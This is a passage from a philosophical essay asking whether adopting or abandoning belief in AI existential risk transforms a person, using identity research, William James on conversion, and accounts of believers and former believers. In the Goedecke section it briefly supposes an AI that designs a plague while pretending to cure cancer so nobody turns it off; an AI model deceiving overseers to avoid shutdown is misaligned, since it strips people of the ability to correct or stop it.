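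None of the traits was a belief about the future, so we can't tell directly from the studies how people would rate a new view of AI. The closest traits were religious. Participants thought an old friend who had become spiritual would have changed about as much as one who had become honest (64 and 61 percent). People may therefore think that the AI risk worldview changes a person a good deal if they see it as something like a faith or a moral commitment, but probably not if they see it as a forecast.

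People also rate a change as less disruptive when it is an improvement. Molouki and Bartels told some participants to imagine that their characteristics would improve, and others that their characteristics would get worse. The average disruption rating was 27 for improvement and 50 for deterioration. People expect to become better as they get older, so an improvement fits the person they already thought they were becoming.

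Molouki, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity*, combine this with the finding that people regard a trait as more central when they think it causes, or results from, many of their other traits. Chen and Urminsky (2016), in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept*, gave 239 people a list of 16 features, such as honesty, shyness and favourite hobbies, and asked which caused which. Participants who described themselves, rather than someone else, judged that losing features with more causal links would disrupt their identity more, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 features. The average correlation within one person's answers was lower, at 0.34, and fell to 0.15 for the 12 features that the researchers had expected to matter most. The number of links therefore helps separate central features such as honesty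 from less central ones such as height, but is much less helpful for ranking central features such as honesty and loyalty against each other.

A belief about AI can become part of someone's self-conception as more of their life comes to depend on it. At first it may affect only an occasional argument at dinner. Five years later it may explain why they have their job, live in San Francisco and have no pension, and how they met most of their friends. Giving up the belief would then unsettle much of what they think of as their life, even if their credence had stayed at 20 percent until then.

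The finding about improvement also suggests that asking converts whether they have changed is unreliable. Someone who thinks worrying about AI has made them more responsible may say they are the same person as before, only more so. Nathan, the student whose altruism faded, might feel that he had changed much more, because he sees the change as a loss. Participants in all these studies only imagined changes, though, and people who go through real ones may judge them differently.

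### Is the earlier self gone?

Some philosophers describe transformation in much stronger terms. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote that big decisions can irrevocably turn someone into a different person. Paul has written of experiences that replace a person's core preferences with very different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "Replacement Model" on which the person who existed before the transformation ceases, in a literal sense, to exist.

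It is hard to believe that anyone who comes to fear AI literally becomes a different person. If they borrowed money from their sister beforehand, they still owe it to her. And if the earlier person had ceased to exist, nobody would have *become* worried about AI, because a new person who was already worried would have replaced them.

Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, avoids this problem by distinguishing two ways of being the same person. A religious convert is metaphysically the same person before and after, and so can still owe old debts. But the convert may have a different practical identity, which includes core preferences, life goals, ways of getting around in the world and the sense of a continuous first-person point of view. Chan thinks practical identity is what matters for self-interest, and uses this against Pascal's wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God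 because believers may win infinite happiness. If faith would give me a new practical identity, she argues, the happiness would not benefit me in the sense the wager requires.

Practical identity has several parts, and some can change while others don't. A woman who leaves banking for AI safety may have new goals and a new way of reading the news, but the same marriage, politics and sense of humor. It makes more sense to ask how much of her practical identity has changed than whether she is still the same person.

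People do sometimes speak as if a former self could die. In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist will inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer might tell a friend, "If I ever say we have to build it first, that won't be me talking." Five years later, they might say that the company has to build it first and think that they have merely matured.

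Molouki and Bartels's results help explain why the two selves would disagree. The new recruit foresees a moral decline, which people find very disruptive to identity, while the senior manager looks back on an improvement, which people don't find very disruptive. The two could agree on every fact about what had changed and still disagree about whether the recruit had survived. This is a reason to treat claims that someone has been replaced as partly judgments about whether the change was good, and to be wary of using them to measure how large it was.

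### When an idea moves to the centre

In *James on Conversion*, an extract from *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the American psychologist and philosopher William James (1902) calls the group of ideas to which a person devotes himself, and from which he works, "the habitual centre of his personal energy". He says people are converted when religious ideas that used to be peripheral in their minds move to this centre and religious aims take over there. This account doesn't suppose that the convert is replaced by someone else.

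A change of this kind need not involve any new belief or basic desire. Suppose Priya read about AI risk in 2019, put the chance of extinction at 20 percent, thought this was terrible, and mentioned it about twice a year. In 2026 she still says 20 percent and still wants humanity to survive. But now she thinks about AI when she wakes up, chooses friends who want to talk about it, and reads news about elections and microchips mainly for what it means for AI. She and her old friends would probably say that she is a different sort of person.

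Paul's categories can partly describe Priya. If she now defines herself by her concern about AI, she has changed personally. But Paul also requires a new kind of experience, and Priya need not have had one. Dietrich and List could say that the future of humanity motivates her more than it did, and they would probably be right. But their theory is about how people rank options, while James's description also covers what she notices and thinks about when she has nothing to choose. James's account seems to fit better than Paul's for people who accepted the argument years before it took over their lives.

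It also fits too many other people. Training for a marathon, caring for a sick parent or following a football team can move to the centre of someone's life. James's word "habitual" excludes the shortest episodes, and a story he tells in *Lectures 11, 12, and 13* shows why it should. During a flood in India, people and wild animals took refuge on the same high ground. A Bengal tiger swam up and lay panting among the people, so terrified that an Englishman could walk up to it and shoot it. James writes that fear had "formed a new centre for his character", but it had subdued the tiger's ferocity only temporarily. Someone who can think of nothing else for a fortnight after reading a frightening book may be in the same condition, and it would be premature to call them a convert.

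James's other description of conversion fits the AI case less well. In *Lecture 9*, he says that a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy, gradually or suddenly, through a firmer hold on religious realities. Ellsberg and his colleagues found a sense of purpose in trying to prevent nuclear war, and some people who work on AI safety may have found the same. But coming to believe in the danger can also divide a person or make them unhappy. Carlsmith was intellectually convinced for years while still expecting normality at a gut level, and Nathan became depressed once he felt the danger at a gut level too.

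### Loyalty to another cause

How people see themselves can also determine whether they take up the belief in the first place. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022), Julia Wise describes reading about AI risk on LessWrong in the summer of 2011. She could see how misaligned AI "might be the end of everything", but she was dedicated to global health and didn't want another cause competing with it. The only way to help with AI seemed to be giving money to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, whose work she didn't understand. The people involved all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

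In 2017 a friend and coworker of Wise's became very worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. The friend had once worked at an early version of MIRI, but she was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit and a member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Wise felt she was one of "My People". Wise began to feel viscerally that superhuman AI could be very bad for everything she cared about, and then looked again at what anyone could do about it.

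Wise's view of herself seems to have changed only a little, though it had played a larger part in delaying her change of mind. In 2022 she still valued global health and gave to it. She had become more willing to donate to AI safety, but thought that most of the obvious work already had funding. Her job was already useful to several causes, so she kept it and encouraged other people to consider working on global catastrophes. Because the idea reached her through someone like herself, she didn't have to become a California tech guy to accept it.

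Her account leaves some doubt about what changed her mind. She says that having children gave her a gut feeling that it was extremely important for them to have long, healthy lives. She also says that when she is more depressed, she worries more that many people and animals have lives not worth living, which had made the end of everything seem less bad. In James's terms, AI moved closer to the centre of her concerns, and the friend, the children and her mood may all have contributed.

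Wise draws the lesson that people should listen to those outside their own group. A commenter objected that her story undermines this lesson, because she listened when a friend from her own group was worried. Wise agreed. She replied that in practice people do choose which arguments to examine on arbitrary and tribal grounds, and that she would rather have had a better way to choose. In hindsight, she thinks her annoyance with "AI people" was the clue that group identity was influencing her more than logic was.

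Someone who hears the view from people whose manners and politics they dislike may have to rethink who they are in order to accept it. The same person could accept it from an old friend and hardly change. This makes it hard to infer the strength of the argument from who has accepted it, and we shouldn't assume that a dramatic conversion reflects a strong argument.

### What a resignation can reveal

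Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looks like a much larger change. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and that his announcement had more than 115 million views. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He clearly takes his belief seriously if he gave up that much money over it.

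But people can make sacrifices out of values they have had all along. An accountant who reports her employer's fraud and loses her job may be acting on the honesty her parents taught her. If she had kept quiet, she might have felt that she had become somebody else. Given how much weight people put on moral traits when they judge identity, Coxon may likewise have resigned to stay the person he was. He might equally have cared little about the danger when he took the job and come to care enormously. We would expect the sacrifice in either case, so we would need to know how he saw himself before to tell which is true.

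Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed. Both men could think of themselves as trying to prevent a catastrophe while disagreeing about whether the best place to do it is inside the company. Fortune (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. A scientist can do that because he holds the familiar belief that scientists ought to speak freely, without adopting a new idea of what a scientist is.

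It would therefore be a mistake to count resignations as transformations. Public attention is an even worse guide. Fortune notes that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, a small fraction of what Coxon's got, but audience size doesn't show who had changed more.

### Losing a picture of oneself

Two older researchers had more of their self-conception at stake. One was Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2023 he spoke about losing some of his core beliefs about minds as language models improved. He had spent his career trying to understand how thinking works, and for someone like that, a belief about what machines can do is also a belief about what people are and how special their own thinking is.

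Carel and Kidd argue that people can be epistemically transformed by losing something, such as a certainty or a confidence in their own judgement that they can never quite recover. Hofstadter's remarks fit this description well. But people can experience this kind of loss without thinking extinction is likely. A translator who sees a machine do her work in seconds may feel that she is no longer who she thought she was, even if she fully expects humanity to survive. Some of the change that seems to come from believing in AI risk may therefore come from noticing how capable AI has become.

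Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of today's AI, wrote an essay the same year on the psychological side of facing its risks. His difficulty was about his own past. A doctor who learns that a drug she has prescribed for twenty years has harmed her patients still wants them to be well, and only one of her beliefs has changed. But she thought of herself as someone who had helped people, and now she isn't sure. A researcher who comes to fear the technology he helped create could find himself in the same position, though the same news would not affect a chemistry teacher this way.

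Carel and Kidd describe Thomas Aquinas and Blaise Pascal turning against their earlier intellectual work after religious experiences late in life, with Aquinas dismissing his theology as "straw". Someone in Bengio's position fears instead that their earlier work may have succeeded too well. Bengio is still an AI researcher, and he uses what he learned in his earlier work to make the field less dangerous. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. His role has changed, but he still seems to want science to benefit people.

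### The belief, or the people who share it?

People who adopt the AI risk worldview often change jobs, move to a new city and learn new vocabulary, such as "timelines" (how soon powerful AI will arrive) and "threat models" (the ways it might go wrong). Any of these changes could affect how they see themselves.

In an example from Carel and Kidd, a White person lives in a neighbourhood where most residents are not White. Over the years they see officials dismiss their neighbours, public services fail and police treat local teenagers roughly. They come to see these events as evidence of racism, where they might once have called each one a mishap. Carel and Kidd attribute this to "socialisation effects", by which our values come to resemble those of the people around us. But the resident has also seen a lot of evidence. A new employee at an AI safety organisation is likewise exposed to both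 evidence and social influence, reading alarming test results in the morning and having lunch with people who are all alarmed.

To separate the two influences, we could compare four groups. Some people come to believe in the danger and keep their old job and friends. Others take an accounting post at an AI safety charity because it pays well, and never share its fears. Others do both, and the remaining group does neither. Suppose that after five years we measured how far each group's self-conception had changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, and got these results:

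| | Old job and friends | New job and friends |
|---|---|---|
| Does not adopt the belief | 10 | 35 |
| Adopts the belief | 15 | 45 |

In this invented example, the belief adds 5 points for people who stay where they are and 10 for those who move, while moving adds 25 points for nonbelievers and 30 for believers. Most of the change would come from the new job and friends. Someone looking only at believers who had moved would see 45 points and might attribute all of them to the belief.

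Even this comparison could mislead, because people don't join at random. Those who already feel the danger vividly, or who want a cause to devote themselves to, are more likely to apply for the jobs, so some of the difference between the groups would have existed before anyone joined. To measure that earlier difference, a researcher would have to question people before they encountered the idea, which is difficult because nobody knows who will later be convinced.

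Some people believe in the risk and carry on much as before. Wise is close to this, as she kept her job and most of her commitments. Some writers think more people should do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes the danger very seriously, argues in his 2023 post *Practical Advice for the Worried* that worried people should largely go on living normal lives. His advice would make little sense if believing the risk is high necessarily took over a person's life.

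Advice is weaker evidence than practice, and someone who still goes to work, saves and coaches the school football team may have changed in ways their routine doesn't show. They might privately think of themselves as living in the last years of human history. But if they don't often think about it, and it explains little else about them, then on both James's account and Chen and Urminsky's it remains peripheral to who they are.

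### Change without a turning point

One objection is that people who can't name the moment they changed have made a series of small adjustments rather than had a transformative experience. This would rule out Borretti, who went from optimism to alarm through many small pieces of evidence.

Carel and Kidd reply that small adjustments can add up to a transformation. Repeated slights, each trivial on its own, can distort how a person sees themselves, and people learn patience or come to terms with their own mortality without any single dramatic event. Carel and Kidd cite Agnes Callard, who holds that someone can become a mother, a wife or a pilgrim without any decision that made them one. Borretti never decided to become alarmed either, and one paper that a machine seemed to have written would not have been enough to change a worldview.

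Their reply has a drawback. Carel and Kidd accept that, on their broad reading, new experiences change people every day, and that the idea of transformative experience can describe how anyone grows up and grows old. If so, nearly everyone goes through a transformation over ten years, whether or not they spend that time worrying about AI. To learn whether the worry made a difference, we would have to ask whether worriers changed more than other people of the same age, or in a different direction.

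Gradual change is also harder for the person to notice. Someone who moves a little each month sees no difference from the month before, and if they like where they are going, they may never feel that they left an old self behind. Wise's story has a turning point in 2017, when her friend became worried. But by then Wise had known the argument for six years, and there were more projects she could understand, such as work on AI policy, so the same conversation in 2011 might have had no effect.

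## Is rejecting or leaving the view the same kind of change?

Suppose a book club chooses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hannah won't open it because she thinks the subject is hype. Leo reads all of it and isn't persuaded. Carla agrees with the book on Monday and with a hostile review on Tuesday. Tom believed its claims ten years ago but no longer does. If polled that Tuesday, all four would say that AI probably won't end humanity, but only Tom has given up a settled belief.

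Blanchard and Paul hold that someone who becomes irreligious turns into a different kind of person, just as a convert does. Their imagined sceptic finds the world more precious because there is no afterlife. Leaving a faith may well change a person in this way, but someone who has never thought about God hasn't become a different person by not believing. Similarly, whether rejecting AI existential risk changes someone depends partly on what they thought and did before rejecting it.

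### Declining to engage

Some people reject the question of how likely extinction is. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the right response to the warnings is to address their framing, which he thinks the AI industry has imposed, rather than the probabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) denies that the term has ever named a coherent set of technologies. People use it for systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate languages and match photographs of faces. If she is right, asking how likely AI is to end humanity is a bit like asking how likely chemicals are to make you ill, since the answer depends on which ones you mean.

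Someone who thinks this has no credence in the general claim to raise or lower. They presumably still have a view about narrower claims, such as whether a company will build a system that outwits its makers and kills them. Not everyone who declines thinks the danger is imaginary. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith grants that a super-smart AI might conceivably kill us all, and he doesn't think the people who worry about it are silly, but he feels he has little to add.

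If Hannah leaves the book shut, whatever her reasons, her credence, feelings, desires and view of herself stay the same. It could be different for someone who makes rejecting a view their vocation. An atheist who runs the local secular society, campaigns against school prayers and met most of her friends that way has given religion a large place in her life, unlike her indifferent neighbour. A public critic of AI hype might change just as much, but through years of work as a critic.

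### Reading everything and staying unconvinced

In his September 2026 blog post *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Sean Goedecke says he has been on the fringes of this world for his whole adult life. He has read all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's more than a million words of essays on rationality, and spent years on LessWrong. He rejects some of the usual objections. For example, he points out that an AI capable of designing a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, so nobody would know to turn it off. He thinks the behaviour of today's AI agents seems to vindicate many of the early worries. Yet he remains "conflicted", because language models are much more human-like than the alien minds in the old scenarios, and because the whole idea seems to him too silly to believe.

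When a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing-sounding argument, Goedecke goes with the intuition. Carlsmith accepted the arguments years before the danger felt real to him, but for Goedecke it would have to start feeling real before his credence could rise very far. His rule is a sensible defence against clever nonsense, since it makes sense to reject a proof that 1 equals 2 even before finding the mistake. The rule works less well when the subject is unlike anything that formed the intuition. Many nineteenth-century doctors, for example, found it absurd that their own unwashed hands were killing their patients.

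The literature has still affected him. As a young adult he read "Meditations on Moloch", an essay about how competition drives people into outcomes none of them want, and it made him want to get into AI. He can also explain the outlook of a believer who thinks they could build a safe superintelligence, and who therefore ought to wake up every morning afraid that somebody else has built a dangerous one. Hardly anything in his account suggests that he has lived with that fear, but he defines himself partly by contrast with people who have. He says he is not a card-carrying rationalist, is a deontologist (someone who judges actions by duties and rules, not just results), and doesn't even live in San Francisco. This is a small change in how he sees himself, and someone who had never met the rationalists wouldn't have had it.

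People who stay unconvinced can learn a good deal, too. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin admits to having seriously underrated the AI industry and to having thought AI-trained industrial robots weren't going to happen. Constantin still thinks that invention needs real experiments, and that current models lack the goal-seeking that humans and other mammals have. Several of Constantin's beliefs moved towards the AI risk worldview, but the main doubts remained. Engagement can also make people less convinced, as it did with the two experts who lowered their estimates after hearing Soares at Harvard.

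### Duck, then rabbit

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Samuel compares reading the two camps to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. AI looked like a rabbit while Samuel was reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Then, after a moment of scepticism, Samuel would look up the normal-technology camp's views, find compelling arguments there too, and see a duck.

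A switch that someone makes and undoes within days can't be a personal transformation. A want that vanishes when someone reads a different article hasn't organised their other wants, so it was never a core preference. Someone who converts on their deathbed and dies the next morning may still have changed deeply, because they would have gone on believing if they had lived, so the shortness of the episode isn't quite the reason. Samuel stopped seeing the rabbit after looking at the other side's arguments. For an afternoon, a reader in this position may really want to give up journalism and campaign against AI, but we would say they got carried away, as we do of people who come home from films about Antarctica wanting to be explorers.

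A reader's credence also shouldn't swing as far as the picture does. People looking at the drawing can't see both animals at once, but they can know all along that it is ambiguous. If a reader feels 80 percent sure of doom while reading one side and 10 percent sure while reading the other, and has no reason to trust either mood more, their credence should be about 45 percent throughout. Such swings would fit Katja Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at a time.

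Samuel took the difficulty as a sign that these were two worldviews and not just two sets of arguments. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the duck-rabbit drawing is just as hard to see both ways at once, and ducks and rabbits aren't worldviews. But Samuel usually finds it easy to compare an argument with a counterargument, so the unusual trouble still counts as some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another, but Samuel had trouble without being committed to either.

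Some people go back and forth over a longer period. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety. They had grown less and less impressed by Yudkowsky's case for doom, and while helping to make a video about his book they began to find it silly. They put their p(doom) at between 5 and 15 percent, based on "emotional vibes". Later the danger felt real to them for the first time. So a person can have a believer's job, colleagues and vocabulary before having much of the feeling, and can stay in the same job as the feeling changes.

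### People who gave something up

In the case of Ruth's pension, the test was whether she would start saving again once her credence fell. People who leave the view can see whether their own behavior changes back in the same way.

Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, read *Superintelligence* in about 2016 and became what he calls a doomer. He didn't think he could contribute much himself, but was glad that clever people were working on the problem. By 2025 his p(doom) had "dropped off a cliff". He had come to think that AI as general as a human mind was not close, because language models have nothing at stake and so can't want anything, and because they can't create new explanations. He also decided that superintelligence was an incoherent idea, since a mind that can explain anything at all can in principle explain everything that can be explained. And he doubted the orthogonality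 thesis, the claim that an AI could combine great intelligence with any goal, because he thought that better reasoners would arrive at better morals.

Meadows lost his fear, but little else about him changed. He still worries about lost jobs, scams and people using AI to make bioweapons, and he advises readers to keep paying into their retirement funds for now. Nothing suggests that he wanted different things while he was afraid.

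Meadows's new beliefs are also open to evidence. He wrote that AI short of true general intelligence would make no great creative leaps without a human in the loop. About a year later, Goedecke mentions AI's huge breakthroughs in mathematics, which weaken that reason considerably. Meadows had begun to move back even before then. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he replied to some of the hundreds of responses and concluded that he had probably shifted slightly towards the doomers. He now gave more weight to the danger of a mind that thought vastly faster than ours. He answered the suggestion that he was still a doomer, only with longer timelines, by saying that such a mind would be the same kind of thing as we are and could teach us whatever it knew.

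Marginal Revolution's *Roko on AI risk* (2025) reproduces a post by another early adherent, known as Roko, who now thinks the movement was wrong in all its core claims about AI risk. Roko's argument, too, is about AI rather than values. One of those claims was that AIs would be alien to us, but the first workable ones turned out to be models of human language.

Beth had more to give up, because she had thought of working in AI safety. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, she traces her belief largely to errors in her thinking, one of which was about words. "Self-driving car" suggests something with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows rules its engineers wrote beforehand. When she reworded arguments for AI risk in the second way, she found none that stayed convincing. She had learned no new facts about AI but saw the old ones in a new light, which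 is the kind of change Blanchard and Paul describe, except that it led her out of the belief. Her examples, such as image classifiers and YouTube's autoplay, are very different from today's AI agents, so the rewording might not work as well now.

Another error was that she wanted the risk to be real. She felt that her skills in mathematics and computing could bring her wealth, fun, respect and power, which left only "cosmic significance" to wish for, and the chance to save the universe offered it. This reverses the usual question, because here a desire helped to produce the belief. On the other side of the debate, *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of the rival view mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its writer admits to wanting that too. Both explanations could be right, but they wouldn't help us predict what AI will do.

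Beth also noticed that people write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but the chance of saving them as a percentage, which makes tiny chances look absurd. Suppose 10⁴⁰ future lives are at stake. If her work had a one in a million chance of saving them, it would save 10³⁴ lives in expectation. She thinks there is a good argument that the chance of AI safety work being effective is below 10⁻⁵⁰, in which case it would save less than a ten-billionth of one life in expectation. Such a figure seems hard to justify, since it is roughly the chance of guessing which atom of the Earth a stranger has in mind. But the arithmetic shows how the case for a career can disappear while she values each life as much as before. She dropped the plan when she lost the belief, so her wish to work in AI safety was a derived preference. She doesn't say whether she still wants cosmic significance.

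Other people give up the role but keep the concern. *Changing the world for the worse* is by someone whose job in effective altruism involved supporting AI safety, and who came to fear that investment in it had mainly sped up AI. They quit, burned out and disillusioned, in the month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and have done nothing in the field since. They still care about the world, and for years have felt vaguely guilty about no longer working on its biggest problems, which suggests that they still judge themselves by the old standard.

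### An apostate who still expects extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres is harder to classify. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres left the evangelical faith they grew up in and embraced transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres later wrote a book defending longtermism, which makes influencing the far future a key moral priority. By 2021 they called longtermism quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world, in an essay quoted in the MetaFilter thread *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021). Torres now describes themself as an "ardent apostate" from the whole family of movements.

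But Torres still expects a catastrophe. They told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build superhuman AI would leave our species sidelined and eliminated. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would welcome a superintelligence that shared human values. Earlier we gave that outcome a value of 100, a hostile superintelligence −100 and building neither 0, so good enough odds would make building worthwhile. Suppose Torres gives the friendly version −50, because something else would replace us. With a 90 percent chance of the friendly version, building is worth 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−100) = −55. Even if the friendly version were certain, building would be worth −50, which is still worse than not building, so no progress in alignment research could change Torres's mind.

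This is how someone would reason if their core preferences had changed from wanting to transcend humanity to wanting it to remain. But Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critical reply to Torres, describes Torres as a longtermist philosopher who became convinced that the ideology was deeply harmful. If that is the whole story, Torres may always have wanted people to flourish and changed their mind about whether these movements would help.

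The dispute is partly about what counts as extinction. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who criticises Torres in the same article, calls Yudkowsky one of the most profoundly anti-death people they have ever met. Brennan suggests that a digital copy with their memories, personality and preferences would still be Ozy, which Torres apparently denies. So Brennan and Torres could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether anybody had died.

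Torres's self-conception has changed more clearly than their credence. A person who calls themself an apostate defines themself by what they left, and Torres has spent years studying and criticising the movements they once belonged to. In James's terms, those ideas are still at the centre of Torres's energy, though Torres now works against them, so leaving a view needn't move its subject back to the edge of someone's life.

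All these people wrote or spoke publicly about leaving. Someone who stops worrying about AI because they have a new baby and a long commute is unlikely to publish an essay about it, though this may be a common way to leave.

### What remains when the belief has gone

In the earlier example, a hospital mistakenly told a healthy woman that she was dying. When it admits the error, her credence that she will die soon returns to its previous level, but she still remembers the weeks she spent believing she was dying. She can imagine the dread she felt then, and would recognise it if another scan looked bad.

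Similarly, someone who leaves the AI risk worldview gives up a belief but still knows what it was like to hold it. Two people may both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent today, though one has always thought so and the other spent ten years at 50 percent. A survey of their current estimates would get the same answer from both, but if a startling new model appeared next week, only the former believer would recognize the fear it might provoke.

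If leaving mirrors joining, though, someone who leaves may lose access to the old outlook, as Blanchard and Paul's converts can. An adult can remember being terrified of the wardrobe at five, yet be unable to see it that way or summon up the fear now. This kind of loss does happen, but much of it is due to the passage of time. A believer who has got used to the danger over ten years may find the dread of the first month just as hard to recapture.

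Leaving the view can even teach someone what relief from that fear feels like, which they couldn't have learned without first having the fear. The relief will be newer to some people than to others. Torres had already left one faith before leaving transhumanism, and might have found the second departure more familiar.

Losing the belief doesn't change the rest of a person's life in any one way. Urgency should fade if it came only from the credence, as it seems to have done for Meadows. Friendships may survive, since Brennan regularly goes to parties where about half the guests think the other half is driving humanity extinct, but those that depend on a shared job may end soon after it does. Somebody who stops fearing extinction might keep working at an AI safety organisation because they think its research helps to prevent fraud, or because they like their colleagues. If they had come to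 value the work for its own sake, they would still value it after losing the belief.

### Does rejecting the view mean adopting another one?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In the later guide, they reduce it to the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so individuals and institutions get many chances to shape the results, even if AI begins to improve itself. They consider this a weak claim that many people already hold without saying so.

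If they are right about that, Leo may finish the book, find it unconvincing and go on assuming about AI what he has always assumed about technology. It would be odd to say that he had adopted a worldview, since a person can doubt a claim without having a theory to put in its place.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the view a much more definite form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology with the potential for broad benefits. They expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They think institutions keep society stable but need serious reform, and they want many defences against AI's risks, with much more attention to society's resilience. Their position has all the parts of a worldview on Samuel's definition, including assumptions, predictions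 and values. They also have their own way of weighing evidence, distrusting tests with easily checked answers and preferring to set AI long, messy tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues place their position on a chart with two questions, which works out roughly as follows.

| | Takes the obstacles to AI's effects lightly | Takes the obstacles seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's power to transform society seriously** | Superintelligence will sweep every obstacle aside | AI will transform society, at a pace that institutions help to set |
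| **Doubts AI's power to transform society** | AI doesn't matter much either way | Technology must fit existing professions and rules |

For example, someone in the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone in the bottom right replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how to speed them up without defeating their purpose.

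They put many AI chief executives in the top left box and add that some of the industry's strongest critics share that worldview. So a person can stop fearing superintelligence and start looking forward to it without leaving the box. Such a person has rejected the AI risk view but kept its largest assumption, that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide everything. Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction, from looking forward to superintelligence to fearing it.

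Not everyone who rejects the fear of extinction ends up agreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor, either. Meadows expects that people could one day create a successor species, which would not be a normal technology, and he hopes they won't for now. Audrey Watters (2026) also rejects the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of superintelligence still shapes the debate, and offer their own framework.

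The more the old view explained for someone, the more they need a replacement after leaving it. If Tom once took every flattering chatbot as an early sign of machines that nobody could control, he now needs another explanation for the flattery. A colleague who ticked "somewhat likely" in a poll and later changed their answer doesn't need a replacement.

People can also organise their lives around the rival view. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it and began expanding it into a book. In November 2026, they and Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL to pursue its agenda. A lawyer who left her firm to work there on faster drug trials might come to see herself differently, even if she had never feared that AI would kill her.

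## What does the answer mean for disagreement over AI risk?

Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets £43 each while the other gets £45. They are about equally good at arithmetic and looked at the same bill, so each should become less sure and add it up again. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers because they have about equally good evidence and reasoning ability for judging the question. If coming to believe in AI existential risk only changes a person's beliefs, people who disagree about it can do much the same. They can share their evidence, look for mistakes, and move closer together or at least find the source of their disagreement.

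If coming to believe in AI existential risk is transformative, disagreement over it would be harder to resolve. Someone who comes to believe in the risk and a friend who doesn't may be unable to imagine each other's outlooks. They could agree on every number in a test report, yet one could see a warning and the other a software fault, with neither able to explain why. Religious converts and their friends have long had this problem, so philosophers' arguments about them may apply to AI, at least in part.

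### When a friend converts

De Cruz, in *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, imagines two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who have been friends since graduate school. Both know the arguments about God and think the case for theism is poor. When they meet at a conference after a year apart, Miguel learns that Catherine now believes in God. He asks why, but she only has time to say that she changed her mind before she has to leave for the airport. Should Miguel now be less sure that there is no God?

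Conciliationists think we should revise our view when a peer disagrees with us, while others think we may stand firm. Either way, Miguel has to decide whether Catherine is a peer. Under David Christensen's Independence Principle, he must judge her reliability about God without relying on the reasoning behind his own view. Otherwise he could dismiss anybody who disagreed with him just for disagreeing. The principle works well when two friends calculate different shares of a restaurant bill. But if a friend sincerely said that 2 + 2 = 5, we would think something had gone wrong with the friend, and we wouldn't become less confident that it is 4.

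De Cruz observes that people sometimes treat a religious conversion as a sign of lost judgment (Josh was so reasonable until he joined Scientology) and sometimes as a reason to take the religion seriously (Yehuda might be right about Judaism). Sociologists have found that people often convert partly because of friendships with members of the new religion or tension in their lives, and neither has any bearing on whether God exists. But most people acquired their original beliefs in a similar way, for instance from their parents. De Cruz sees no general reason to think that the influences behind a conversion are worse than those behind the belief it replaced.

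She concludes that Miguel should give some weight to Catherine's new belief and write to ask for her reasons. He already knew that 73 percent of academic philosophers are atheists and that most people in the world are not, so he learns little from one more theist. But Catherine shared his training and had weighed the same arguments, so she may now have a reason he hasn't considered.

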